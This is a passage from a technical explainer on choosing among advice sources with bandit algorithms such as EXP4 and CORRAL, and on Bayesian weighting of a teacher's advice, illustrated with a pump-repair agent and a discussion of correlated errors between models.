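Here G is the best source's total reward, K is the number of actions and N is the number of sources. The learning rate is γ/K. The first term has two parts: random picks cost up to γG, and the other 0.72γG allows for the noise in the credits. The second term is the price of starting with no idea which source is best. A larger γ raises the first term and lowers the second, and the best compromise gives

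regret ≤ 2.63 × √(G × K × ln N).

The proof tracks the total weight of all the sources. In the worked round, the average credit was (0.75 + 0 + 2.25)/3 = 1, which equals the agent's reward. This always holds when the agent draws from the mixture and the average uses the sources' weights. The total weight therefore grows roughly in step with the agent's earnings. In the worked round, with a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, it grew by a factor of 1.110. This is slightly more than 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 because the exponential amplifies large credits.

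The total weight is also at least the weight of the best source, which grows with that source's credits. So the best source can be ahead of the agent by at most the accumulated excess plus ln N divided by the learning rate. The second term arises because the best source began with only 1/N of the total weight. The excess depends on the squares of the credits. When the agent draws an action of probability p, the weighted average of these squares is at most 1/p, but this happens only a fraction p of the time. Each action therefore adds at most 1 to the average, and K actions add at most K.

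This argument holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, even if they drift or an adversary chose them. The number of sources matters little, since going from 3 sources to 300 multiplies the bound by only 2.3.

Such generality makes for a weak promise in short runs. G can't exceed the number of rounds T, so with 3 repairs, 3 sources and 200 faults the regret is at most 67. If the best source fixes 160 faults, EXP4 is certain to average only about 93, whereas picking repairs at random would average 133. The guarantee becomes better than random repairs after about 1,300 faults, and after 20,000 the loss is at most 0.034 per fault. Later analysis has lowered the constant from 2.63 to about 1.41, but even that promises only 124 repairs in 200. EXP4 will usually do better than its worst case, though an agent that expects 200 faults can't rely on the theorem to justify it. (The proof would also call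 for a learning rate of about 0.03 in a run of that length. The worked round used 0.1 to make the change in the weights visible.)

These bounds hold on average over the agent's random draws, so a single run may do worse. Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2010) presented a variant, EXP4.P, whose regret is at most of order √(K × T × ln(N/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. For three sources and 95% certainty, the logarithm rises from ln 3 to ln 60, which nearly doubles the square root. *Explore no more* (2015) removes the deliberate random picks and lowers the constant in this kind of guarantee from 6 to about 2.8.

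A designer who trusts the teacher from the start can give it a larger initial weight, an option noted in *Importance Sampling in Expensive Finite-Sum Optimization via Contextual Bandit Methods* (2026). By the argument above, ln N then becomes the logarithm of the total starting weight divided by the best source's starting weight. With weights of 3 for the teacher and 1 for each of the others, this term falls from 1.10 to 0.51 if the teacher is the best source and rises to 1.61 if it isn't. Misplaced trust therefore does fairly little harm, provided that every source starts with some weight.

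### Could another rule do much better?

Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, showed that in the worst case the answer is no. If there are at least twice as many sources as actions, and the run is long enough, any rule can face a problem on which its regret is at least a constant times

√(T × K × ln(N/K)).

Kale had published a matching upper bound in 2014. The best lower bound before the new one was smaller, and the researchers who proved it had conjectured that it was the true limit. If they had been right, a better rule might have been possible.

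The proof divides the sources into about K/2 groups. The sources in each group recommend one of two actions reserved for that group, and exactly one of the two is right in any round. One source is right with probability 1/2 + ε, and every other source is right half the time. The agent has to search group by group, and it needs about ln(N/K)/ε² rounds to tell whether a group contains the better source. If ε is so small that the whole search takes longer than T rounds, the agent loses about ε in each of the T rounds. The largest ε for which this holds is about √(K × ln(N/K) / T), and multiplying it by T gives the bound. The advice in this construction depends on the agent's earlier choices, but Chase and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds when it doesn't.

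EXP4 was therefore already close to the limit. With 1,000 sources and 10 actions, replacing ln N with ln(N/K) lowers the square root by only 18%. The new result matters to a designer who wants to add very many sources. It changes nothing for an agent with three sources and three repairs, because the limit was already known to be of order √(T × N) when sources don't outnumber actions.

### What agreement saves

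A simpler rule would treat each source as an arm of a bandit, follow one source per fault and credit only that source with the result. This wastes information, as course notes from the University of Washington show with an example of four experts who recommend advertisements. Two experts recommend the same ad, the algorithm follows one of them, and the ad gets no click. The other expert's recommendation would have failed too, but the simpler rule doesn't count the failure against that expert.

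The same thing happens with the pump if the policy and the teacher both recommend cleaning. Under EXP4 with equal weights, the probability of cleaning is 7/9, so a success earns both sources an estimated reward of 1.29. Under the simpler rule, the agent follows the teacher with probability 1/3. When it does, a success earns the teacher a credit of 3 and the policy nothing. Both methods are right on average, but the simpler one makes larger, rarer corrections. Its regret bound contains N where EXP4's contains K, so with 30 technicians and 3 repairs its bound is about three times as large.

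EXP4 loses this advantage when there are more actions than sources. In *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, McMahan and Streeter replace K with a measure of disagreement, S. In each round, they take the highest probability that any source gives each action and add these up. S is the largest of these sums, and it never exceeds the number of actions or the number of sources. If every source names a single action, a round's sum is the number of different actions named. The worked round's sum is 1 + 1 + 1/3 = 2.33. Their algorithm recalculates how to spread its exploration in each round. In an example with 10,000 actions, 1,000 sources, 100,000 rounds and S = 20, its regret is at most 0.097 per round. The bound is 0.689 for the simpler rule and 2.178 for EXP4, and the EXP4 bound guarantees nothing when the largest possible reward is 1.

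When the policy and the teacher recommend the same repair, the agent can test both with one trial, but they get the same credit, so the result doesn't help it choose between them. If they agree on nine faults in ten, only about 20 of 200 faults provide any evidence about which is better.

### When the best single source isn't good enough

EXP4's regret is measured against the best single source, which may be poor. Suppose the policy always recommends resetting and the teacher always recommends cleaning, so that the best source fixes 70% of faults. An agent that matches it would have no regret, even though the valve repair would have fixed 80%. A designer can prevent this by adding three sources that each always recommend a different repair. This raises the benchmark to 80%, but going from 3 to 6 sources also raises the regret bound by 28%.

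A teacher that is good in some situations and bad in others causes a different problem. Suppose now that the pump has a pressure alarm and a temperature alarm, which go off equally often, and the repairs have the following success rates.

| Rule | Pressure alarm | Temperature alarm | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own policy: always replace the valve | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Teacher: always clean the filter | 90% | 30% | 60% |
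| Follow each of them half the time | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Teacher for pressure, own policy for temperature | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Over many faults, the teacher and the policy earn the same average credit, so their relative weights drift randomly. This drift doesn't affect the repair rate, because any fixed mixture of the two repairs 60% of faults. The agent has no regret against its best source, but over 200 faults it makes 30 fewer repairs than it could have by looking at the alarm.

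One remedy is to keep a separate set of weights for each alarm. Each set then learns from only half of the faults, and the bound on total regret grows by a factor of √2. In general, the factor is the square root of the number of situations, as it is in the bound that *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives for bandits with a separate learner for each situation. In this example, separate weights gain 0.15 repairs per fault. If the actual losses equaled the bounds, that gain would offset the extra regret after about 174 faults. With 50 situations and the same gain per fault, it would take about 37,000 faults.

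Another remedy is to keep one set of weights and add combined sources, such as one that follows the teacher for pressure and the agent's own policy for temperature. Three sources and two alarms allow nine combinations. Including them all raises the bound by the same factor of √2, because ln 9 is twice ln 3. But the designer can choose to add only some of them. Adding only the combination in the last row of the table raises the bound by 12%, and adding a single well-chosen combination would raise it by the same 12% even with 50 alarms. Including every combination for 50 alarms would require about 7 × 10²³ sources, and EXP4 has to update every weight after every fault. So separate weights suit a designer who knows which features of a situation matter but not which source to trust in each, while a few combined sources suit one who already has a theory about the teacher's strengths.

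Research on this kind of advice does not assume that a source is equally good in every case. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) calls the problem "bandits with localized expert advice". In its medical example, the best treatment depends on the patient's records, and each expert estimates how well every treatment would work. *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (2026) considers how to choose among embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, for each query. It measures regret against policies that can choose a different model for each query. It rejects the best single model as a benchmark, partly because a standard bandit algorithm that ignores the structure of the problem already does nearly as well as possible against it.

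A single weight fails in much the same way when a teacher's reliability changes over time rather than with the alarm. EXP4 also needs a recommendation from every source for every fault, which gets expensive if the technician charges for each consultation.

The agent's own learner raises a further difficulty, because its recommendations depend on what the agent has tried. McMahan and Streeter point out that the guarantee compares the agent with the recommendations the learner actually made, not with those it would have made if the agent had followed it from the start. Their extreme case is a source whose advice is perfect only if the agent follows it exactly for the first k rounds. An agent that strays once in those rounds could have very little regret by the formula and still miss almost all the reward the source could have brought. They expect such cases to be rare in practice, and cite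 an experiment in which EXP4 chose among three algorithms that pick examples for a person to label. The algorithms learned from one another's labelled examples, and on some problems the combination did better than any of the three alone.

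## Giving the agent's own learner enough practice

EXP4's guarantee does not account for how good the agent's own learner might have become with more practice. A rule that follows whichever source is currently doing best may never give the learner that practice.

### What practice costs

Suppose the technician's repairs work on 60% of faults, while those of the agent's own learner work on 30% for its first 200 tries and on 90% after that. An agent that follows its own learner from the start has 60 successes after 200 rounds, compared with 120 if it had followed the technician. It then gains 0.3 successes per round on the technician, so it needs another 200 rounds to catch up. Practising first therefore produces more successes only if more than 400 rounds remain when practice begins. Over 2,000 rounds, it yields 60 + 1,620 = 1,680 successes, against 1,200 for always following the technician.

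The agent loses 60 successes by practicing, whenever the practice happens, but spreading it out delays the benefit. In the table, the agent follows the technician in the rounds when it isn't practicing and switches permanently to its own learner after 200 tries.

| Share of rounds given to the own learner | Rounds needed for 200 tries | Successes in 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 1,680 |
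| 1 in 2 | 400 | 1,620 |
| 1 in 5 | 1,000 | 1,440 |
| 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 1,140 |
| None | – | 1,200 |

At one round in ten, the practice takes up the whole run and the agent never recovers its cost.

Standard bandit rules would give the agent's own learner even less practice. If the agent treated the technician and its own learner as two arms, and results matched their averages, UCB1 would try the learner about 100 times in 2,000 rounds and would need about 35,000 rounds to reach 200 tries. An exponential-weight rule in the style of EXP4, with a learning rate of 0.03, would try it only about 77 times, no matter how long the run. Yet an agent that always obeyed the technician would have no regret by EXP4's measure, because the learner's actual recommendations never did better than 30%.

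For the first 200 tries, a learner that will reach 90% performs the same as one that will stay at 30%, so the designer needs an outside estimate of the chance that it will improve. If that chance is q, and the agent gives up after 200 tries without improvement, practice loses 60 successes for certain and gains 0.3 × 1,800 = 540 with probability q. It is worth trying if q is above 1/9. With only 500 rounds left, the possible gain is 90, and q has to be above 2/3.

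### Why no rule works for every learner

In *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) set a stricter goal than EXP4's. Their arbitration rule, which they call a master, should do nearly as well as the best learner would have done alone, with feedback in every round. They proved that no master can achieve this for all learners.

Their example has four actions with fixed losses. In one environment, the first two actions have losses of 0.1 and 0.2, in an unknown order, and the other two have losses of 0.3 and 0.4. In the other environment, the two pairs of losses are swapped. Each pair of actions has its own learner, which tries one of its actions in the first round, works out from the loss which of the two is better, and plays that one from then on. If a learner doesn't see a loss it recognises in the first round, it chooses between its two actions at random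 for the rest of the run.

When run alone, the learner with the better pair loses at most 0.1 in total. But a master has to follow one learner in the first round without knowing the environment, so in at least one environment it picks the wrong learner at least half the time. The learner with the better pair then misses its only chance to learn, and it recommends the worse of its two actions in half of the later rounds. The master can't correct this because it can only choose among the learners' recommendations. The loss averages 0.05 per round, or about 100 over 2,000 rounds, and the total grows in proportion to the length of the run.

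Hardly anyone would build such a brittle learner, so Agarwal and colleagues add a condition that excludes it. Their master follows each learner with some probability p and gives it importance-weighted feedback. Let ρ be the largest value of 1/p during the run and R the learner's regret when it runs alone. The learner is stable if its regret under this feedback is at most

ρ^α × R

on average, for some α above 0 and no greater than 1. The own learner in the pump example fits this with α = 1. Alone, it loses 200 × 0.6 = 120 successes by comparison with a policy that always achieves 90%. If it acts in one round in ten, its recommendations stay that poor for 2,000 rounds, and the loss is 1,200. Thompson sampling and EXP4 are stable with α = 1/2, so following them one time in ten multiplies their regret bound by about 3.2.

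Stability doesn't help if the master lets p fall close to zero. Under EXP3, the version of EXP4 that treats each source as an arm, p can shrink exponentially as a learner's losses add up. The obvious fix is to follow every source with at least some fixed probability p. These forced picks add at most about pT to the regret over T rounds. A learner with α = 1/2, whose regret alone is about √T, now has regret of about √(T/p). Raising p increases the first term and reduces the second. The two are equal when p is T^(−1/3), which gives a total regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, this means following each source with a probability of at least 1% and accepting regret of order 10,000, compared with about 1,000 for the learner alone.

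### How CORRAL keeps a weak learner in play

CORRAL, the master that Agarwal and colleagues designed, removes this penalty with three changes. The simplest is a minimum probability of choosing each source, set at 1/(M × T) for M sources and T rounds. With two sources and 2,000 rounds, the minimum is one in 4,000, which provides almost no practice but keeps ρ finite.

Most of the protection comes from the way CORRAL updates its probabilities, known as a log-barrier update. If η is the learning rate and L a source's accumulated estimated loss, the source's probability is

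p = 1 / (η × L + Z),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. So 1/p grows in proportion to the losses, whereas under EXP3 it grows exponentially. Take a learning rate of 0.03 and results that match their averages. By round 800, an exponential rule would follow the own learner about one time in 1,300, and the log-barrier rule about one time in eight. The own learner would finish its 200 tries after about 870 rounds. It would then need as long again to win back an equal share, so the agent would end with about 1,250 successes, not many more than the technician's 1,200.

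The third change speeds up this recovery. Whenever a source's 1/p passes a threshold, CORRAL raises that source's learning rate slightly (by 14% in a run of 2,000 rounds) and sets the threshold to twice the current 1/p. Learning rates usually fall over time, but here a neglected source needs a higher one so that its later successes count for more. The increases also matter in the proof. Leaving out constants and logarithms, CORRAL's regret against a stable learner is at most

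M/η + T × η − ρ/η + ρ^α × R.

The first two terms are the usual regret from choosing among sources, and the last is the regret added by too little practice. The negative term comes from the rising learning rates. It grows with ρ and can cancel the last term. For a learner with α = 1, this leaves regret of order √(M × T) + M × R. For one with α = 1/2 and regret of about √T, the total is also about √T, without the T^(2/3) penalty. *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (2026) still uses rising learning rates for this purpose.

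To get the full guarantee, the designer must set η from R, the regret of the learner whose performance is in doubt. In the pump example, the theorem's value for η is 1/(40 × 120 × ln 2,000), or about 0.00003. At that rate the two probabilities would hardly move from one half in 2,000 rounds. The agent would make about 1,380 repairs, about as many as if it tossed a coin before each fault.

*Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) shows that other masters share CORRAL's need for prior knowledge. If the best learner's regret grows as some unknown power of T, any master's regret grows as a higher power on some problems. The paper also makes CORRAL easier to use when outcomes come from fixed probabilities. Its version wraps each learner in a procedure that stops the learner's expected regret per round from rising, and gives it ordinary rewards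 only when it acts, so the learner needs no redesign to cope with inflated losses.

### Alternatives when outcomes have fixed probabilities

A pump isn't an opponent, and several later methods take advantage of this. They differ mainly in what they ask the designer to know.

One approach is to be optimistic about learners that haven't finished learning. In *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2021), Arora, Marinov and Mohri apply the upper confidence bound method to learners, with a bonus that includes the reward each may be losing because it is still learning. If the designer knows that the agent's own learner can lose up to 0.6 per try for 200 tries, its score during practice is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. This is higher than the technician's 0.6, so the agent practises without interruption.

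That calculation leaves out the chance that a good learner starts unusually badly. Arora and colleagues prove that running a single copy of each learner can then lead to regret that grows in proportion to T. They instead run about 2 ln T copies of each and judge the learner by its median copy. For 2,000 rounds that means 16 copies, which would need 3,200 tries in total and move the break-even point from 400 rounds to 6,400. The method also requires a regret bound that holds after every try, and it allows only one source to have access to the best action. But its regret beyond that of the best learner grows only with powers of the logarithm of T.

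Regret balancing divides the rounds among sources according to a bound on each source's regret. In *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020), Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues give each source a candidate bound, which may be false. The agent always follows the source whose bound, at its current number of tries, is lowest. Suppose the technician's bound is 0.3 per try and the own learner's is 0.6 per try up to a maximum of 120. The agent then follows the technician twice for every try by its own learner. After 600 rounds both bounds reach 120 and the own learner's stops growing, so the agent follows its own learner in every later round. The total is 60 + 240 + 1,260 = 1,560 successes. The regret is 240, twice what the own learner would have lost alone, because each of the two sources has lost 120.

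If the agent's own learner never improved and its bound were false, a test would eventually remove it. The agent drops a source if its average reward, plus its claimed regret per try and an allowance for noise, is still below what another source has demonstrably achieved. Here that means 0.3 + 120/n < 0.6, so the agent would keep a learner that never improves for at least 400 tries. *Learning Rate-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that overly generous bounds can also make the method spend too long on poor learners.

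Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2023), in *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, do without these candidate bounds. In one version, every source starts with the same small estimate d, and the agent follows the source with the lowest d × √n, where n is its number of tries. When a source fails the test, the agent doubles its d instead of dropping it, so a slow starter always has a way back. But this rule has no way of knowing that the pump learner will improve. If every d starts at 1 and the allowance for noise is left out, the own learner would get about 120 tries in 2,000 rounds and would need nearly 13,000 rounds to reach 200. (The allowance would delay the doublings and give it somewhat more.)

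Another idea is to compare learners after equal amounts of practice, as Bibaut, Chambaz and van der Laan do in *Rate-adaptive model selection over a collection of black-box contextual bandit algorithms* (2020). Their master sometimes picks a source at random. Otherwise it compares each source's average reward over its first n tries, where n is a number of random picks that every source has reached, so a learner with 50 tries isn't compared with one that has had 1,000 on the results of all their tries.

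This is fair between two learners but slow when one source is a teacher who doesn't need practice. The agent's own learner needs 400 tries to overtake the technician's average, because its own average includes its early failures. If the chance of a random pick in round t is 1/√t, which suits learners whose regret grows as √T, each source will take about 160,000 rounds to get 400 random picks. An agent that looked only at the latest 50 tries would notice the improvement much sooner.

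| Method | What keeps the own learner in play | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| CORRAL | Its probability falls slowly and its learning rate rises | The regret of the learner to be matched, and that it is stable |
| UCB-style corralling | A bonus for regret it may still be working off | A regret bound that holds after every try, and that only one source has the best action |
| Balancing and elimination | Each source gets rounds until the claimed regrets are equal | A candidate regret bound for every source, at least one of them true |
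| Data-driven balancing | A failed test reduces its share but never removes it | No regret bounds |
| Equal-practice comparison | Random picks | How fast each learner's regret grows |

Data-driven balancing has the fewest requirements and some experimental support. Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, used it to choose among five copies of a learning algorithm with different step sizes on three simulated movement tasks. An upper confidence bound rule led early but then levelled off because it had settled on a step size that was best only at the start. The two data-driven methods did better than the upper confidence bound rule, CORRAL and two other rules, though each result averages only three runs. On four Atari games, data-driven balancing matched the best of three neural networks while giving that network between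 41% and 58% of the rounds. All the candidates in these tests were learners, so the results don't show how the method would choose between a good teacher and a novice.

The closest theoretical match to the pump problem is the "improving bandit", whose arms give higher rewards the more the agent plays them. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) notes that no useful regret guarantee is possible for this problem, even if every arm's improvement slows down over time. With k arms, the best general guarantee is about 1/√k of the optimal reward. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) adds that any master choosing among algorithms for this problem can have regret that grows in proportion to T.

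Blum and colleagues' rule starts with a random arm and keeps playing it while its reward stays above a rising line, which in the basic version runs from zero to roughly the best arm's final reward. If the line reaches 0.9 at round 2,000, the agent would keep playing an arm with a 30% success rate for 667 tries, which is more than its own learner needs to improve. If it started with the technician, it would switch after 1,333 rounds and still finish with about 1,280 successes. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that improvement slows over time, and the pump learner improves in a sudden jump. The designer also needs to know the length of the run and have a good estimate of the best final reward.

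### Learning from the teacher's rounds

In all these calculations, the agent's own learner gains nothing while the teacher acts. If it can learn by watching, the agent may give up far fewer successes to train it. Suppose each round in which the technician acts is worth a fraction f of one of the learner's own tries. The agent can then follow the technician for 200/f rounds, with a 60% success rate, and switch when its own learner is ready. With f = 1 it gets 120 + 1,620 = 1,740 successes, more than the 1,680 from practising first. The two plans give the same total at f = 1/2, whatever the length of the run. At f = 1/10 the learner is ready only as the 2,000 rounds end.

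Several methods already share some data. When two sources recommend the same action, CORRAL can give both the result. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) goes further by having all its candidates use one estimate built from every round, so none depends on data the agent never collected. But shared data covers only the actions that were taken, so a learner watching a technician who only cleans the filter gets no evidence about the valve.

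In longer tasks, the learner could reweight the teacher's experience by how likely its own policy was to produce it. Afshar and Pacchiano show that this gives the right answer on average, but leave open how it affects learning. The weights can be extreme. If the teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the learner with 20% and 80%, each step multiplies the weight by 4 or by 1/4. After ten steps, the weight can range from about a millionth to about a million.

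Learning from second-hand data can also fail when the data are plentiful. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of identical neural networks on Atari games. One network played, and both learned from the same data in the same order. The passive networks, which did not play, generally failed to learn the games well. Across 57 games, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. The design was based on a 1963 experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one whose movements controlled it developed adequate vision.

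Starting from a good policy didn't prevent this. When the researchers copied a trained network, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's play, the copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. The active player rarely takes actions it rates poorly, so the data contain little information about them. The passive network may overrate such an action and, because it never acts during training, it never gets the results that would correct the error. Extra training on the same data made its performance worse. Training the passive network to reproduce the active one's value estimates, instead of learning from rewards, closed much of the gap and in some games all of it.

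When 10–20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and with half it disappeared. These experiments don't give a value for f, and the network's own play came on top of the active player's, but they suggest that occasional tries can help out of proportion to their number. In the pump example, one round in ten was too little when only the learner's own tries counted. If each of the technician's rounds counted for half a try, the learner would be ready after about 364 rounds on the same schedule, and the agent would finish with 1,680 successes instead of 1,140.

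## Estimating how far to trust the teacher

EXP4 and CORRAL choose one source for each fault and act on its recommendation. An agent with a record of the technician's advice can instead combine the latest recommendation with its own evidence about the current fault.

A simpler example is a pump whose faults have only two causes. Replacing the valve (option A) fixes only a worn valve, and cleaning the filter (option B) fixes only a clogged filter. Exactly one repair works each time, so every result shows whether the technician was right, even if the agent ignored the advice. From its own readings, the agent estimates a 60% chance that A is the better repair. The technician recommends B and has been right 14 times in 20.

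### From a record to a weight

The agent needs to predict how likely the technician is to be right this time. If it started out treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), then after k correct recommendations out of m its prediction is (k + 1)/(m + 2). With 14 correct out of 20, that is 15/22, or about 68%. This is slightly below the observed 70% because some of the technician's success over only 20 cases may be luck.

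Now imagine 220 faults with readings like today's. About 132 have a worn valve and 88 a clogged filter. The technician wrongly recommends cleaning for 7/22 of the worn valves, which is 42 faults, and rightly recommends it for 15/22 of the clogged filters, which is 60. So when the technician recommends cleaning, the valve is to blame in 42 cases out of 102. The chance for A has fallen from 60% to 41%, and the agent should follow the technician. This is Bayes' rule. If a is the agent's own probability for A and r is the technician's predicted accuracy, the chance for A after a recommendation of B is

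a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r].

If the technician has been right 8 times out of 20, r is 9/22 and the chance for A rises to 68%. A technician who is usually wrong is still informative, because their recommendation of B is evidence for A.

| Technician's record | Predicted accuracy | Chance for A after a recommendation of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| 1 in 1 | 67% | 43% |
| 8 in 20 | 41% | 68% |
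| 12 in 20 | 59% | 51% |
| 14 in 20 | 68% | 41% |
| 140 in 200 | 70% | 39% |

The second row looks wrong because one correct recommendation is enough to overrule the agent, and has almost as much effect as 14 correct out of 20. This happens because the uniform prior gives a nearly perfect technician the same probability as a mediocre one. A designer who expects most technicians to be mediocre can start the count at, say, four right and four wrong. The agent then stays with A after a record of 1 in 1 (56%), but still follows the technician after 14 in 20 (46%).

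Taking logarithms turns the rule into a weighted vote. The agent's evidence for A has a weight of ln(60/40) = 0.41 and the technician's recommendation of B has a weight of ln(15/7) = 0.76, so the agent chooses B. With several advisers, the agent adds up the weights on each side and chooses the option with the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove that this vote gives the best chance of being right if the advisers err independently and the prior is correct. Putting the raw success rate into the logarithm instead would give infinite weight to an adviser who has been right three times out of three. In their simulations of five advisers with randomly drawn skills, this raw-rate weight did worse than even a crude weight, the success rate minus one half, until each adviser had about 60 scored cases. The Bayesian weight did better than both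 throughout.

### What has to be true of the record

The calculation used one accuracy for both kinds of fault. Suppose instead that the technician recommends cleaning every time, and that 14 of the last 20 faults happened to be clogged filters. The record is again 14 in 20, but the recommendation carries no information about today's fault, so the chance for A should stay at 60%. To catch this, the agent has to record how often the technician recommends cleaning when the filter is clogged and how often when the valve is worn. The evidence lies in the ratio of the two. (With three or more options, the agent also needs to know how the technician's mistakes divide among the wrong ones.)

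The past cases must also be comparable to the present one. Suppose the technician was right in all 12 cases when the pressure alarm went off, but in only 2 of 8 when the temperature alarm did. The total is still 14 in 20. But if the technician now recommends B, the chance for A is 10% after a pressure alarm and 78% after a temperature alarm.

Success shows that the teacher's advice was right only if the alternative would have failed. In the earlier version of the pump, where cleaning worked on 70% of faults and replacing the valve on 80%, a technician who always recommended cleaning would average 14 successes in 20 without ever recommending the better repair.

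Scoring the teacher by how often it agrees with the agent, which an agent that never sees results may be tempted to do, is worse. If their errors were independent, an agent that is right 60% of the time would agree with a technician who is right 68% of the time on only 54% of faults. It would agree every time with a technician who copied it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this distortion when one language model graded others on multiple-choice questions. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

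### When teacher and agent learned from the same data

The most fragile assumption is that the agent and the teacher make mistakes independently. Berend and Kontorovich regard it as the only truly restrictive one in their setting. If the technician trained the agent, or both studied the same manual, they will tend to be wrong about the same faults.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the overlap. If two sources have error rates e and f, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

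e × f + ρ × √(e(1 − e)) × √(f(1 − f)).

If two sources have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases. If their errors are as correlated as possible, both are wrong in 5% of cases, even though each source is as accurate as before.

The next table applies the formula to the pump, treating the agent's own judgement as a source that is right 60% of the time and the technician as one that is right 68% of the time.

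| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Shared answer is right, when they agree | Agent is right, when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 76% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 71% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 26% | 67% | 28% |

Shared errors make agreement between the agent and the technician less reassuring. They also strengthen the case for following the technician when the two disagree. If the agent also makes most of the technician's mistakes, few of those mistakes can explain a disagreement, so the agent is more likely to be the one that is wrong. The agent's decision in the worked example therefore stays the same, but it should be less confident when the technician agrees with it. This matters if it uses agreement to decide whether a repair needs a further check.

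An agent with several teachers can make the wrong choice if it misjudges whether their errors are independent. Suppose the agent is 75% sure that A is right, and three technicians who are each right 60% of the time all recommend B. If their errors are independent, the probability that A is right drops to 47%, and the agent should choose B. If all three are repeating what they read in the same manual, they count as one technician, so the probability is 67% and the agent should choose A.

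For language models, the second situation is closer to the truth. Kim and colleagues found that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause, though the answers to some questions had probably leaked into that data. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models used as judges provides only about as much independent information as two votes.

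Choosing a teacher from another model family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It depends on the models' error rates as well as on the correlation, so a more independent but less accurate teacher can leave the agent no better off.

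If results are available, the agent can avoid assuming independence by keeping a separate record of the faults on which it and the technician disagreed, though this leaves it with a smaller sample. In the example, the two sources would disagree on about 9 faults in 20 if they were independent, but on only about 4 in 20 if their correlation were 0.6. If no results are available, the agent can find some shared errors by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The check misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

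### Precision and volatility

A record of 149 correct answers out of 218 gives the same predicted accuracy as 14 out of 20, namely 15/22 (68.2%), so both records lead to the same decision now. However, one more mistake would lower the predicted accuracy to 65.2% after the short record, but only to 67.9% after the long one.

The usual measure of such certainty is precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate. In precision weighting, each source counts in proportion to the precision of its prediction. Suppose the agent expects the filter to clog in 10 days, with a standard deviation of 2, and the technician expects 16 days, with a standard deviation of 4. The precisions are 1/4 and 1/16, so the agent's estimate gets 80% of the weight and the combined estimate is 11.2 days. (This also assumes independent errors.)

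Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*, distinguish two reasons an agent may be uncertain. It may have seen too little, or the thing it is estimating may have changed since it last looked. The speed of such change is called volatility, and it adds variance. If drift in the technician's skill since the last check adds 16 to the original variance of 16, the technician's weight falls from 20% to 11% and the combined estimate moves to 10.7 days.

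To make this adjustment, the agent has to know how volatile the technician is. The hierarchical Gaussian filter estimates volatility from the same record as everything else. When applied to an adviser, it has three levels:

1. The lowest level is whether the current piece of advice is right or wrong.
2. The middle level is the adviser's tendency to be right, expressed in log-odds, so that 0 means 50% and 0.76 means 68%. It takes a random step after every piece of advice.
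3. The top level is volatility, which determines how large those steps tend to be. It takes random steps of its own, whose typical size is fixed.

The variance of a step at the middle level is exp(κ × volatility + ω). The constant ω sets the normal amount of drift, and κ sets how strongly the top level affects it. Mathys and colleagues show that one can add more levels in the same way, each controlling the step size of the level below.

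Before each result, the filter adds the expected step variance to the variance of its belief about the adviser's tendency. After the result, it calculates the prediction error, which is the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the predicted accuracy, and moves the belief by this error divided by the belief's updated precision. The arithmetic below shows the update after a wrong recommendation, starting from a belief centred on 0.76 with a variance of 0.2, which is roughly what 14 right out of 20 would justify.

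| | Stable adviser | Volatile adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Step variance added | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Precision before the result | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Precision after the result | 4.2 | 1.2 |
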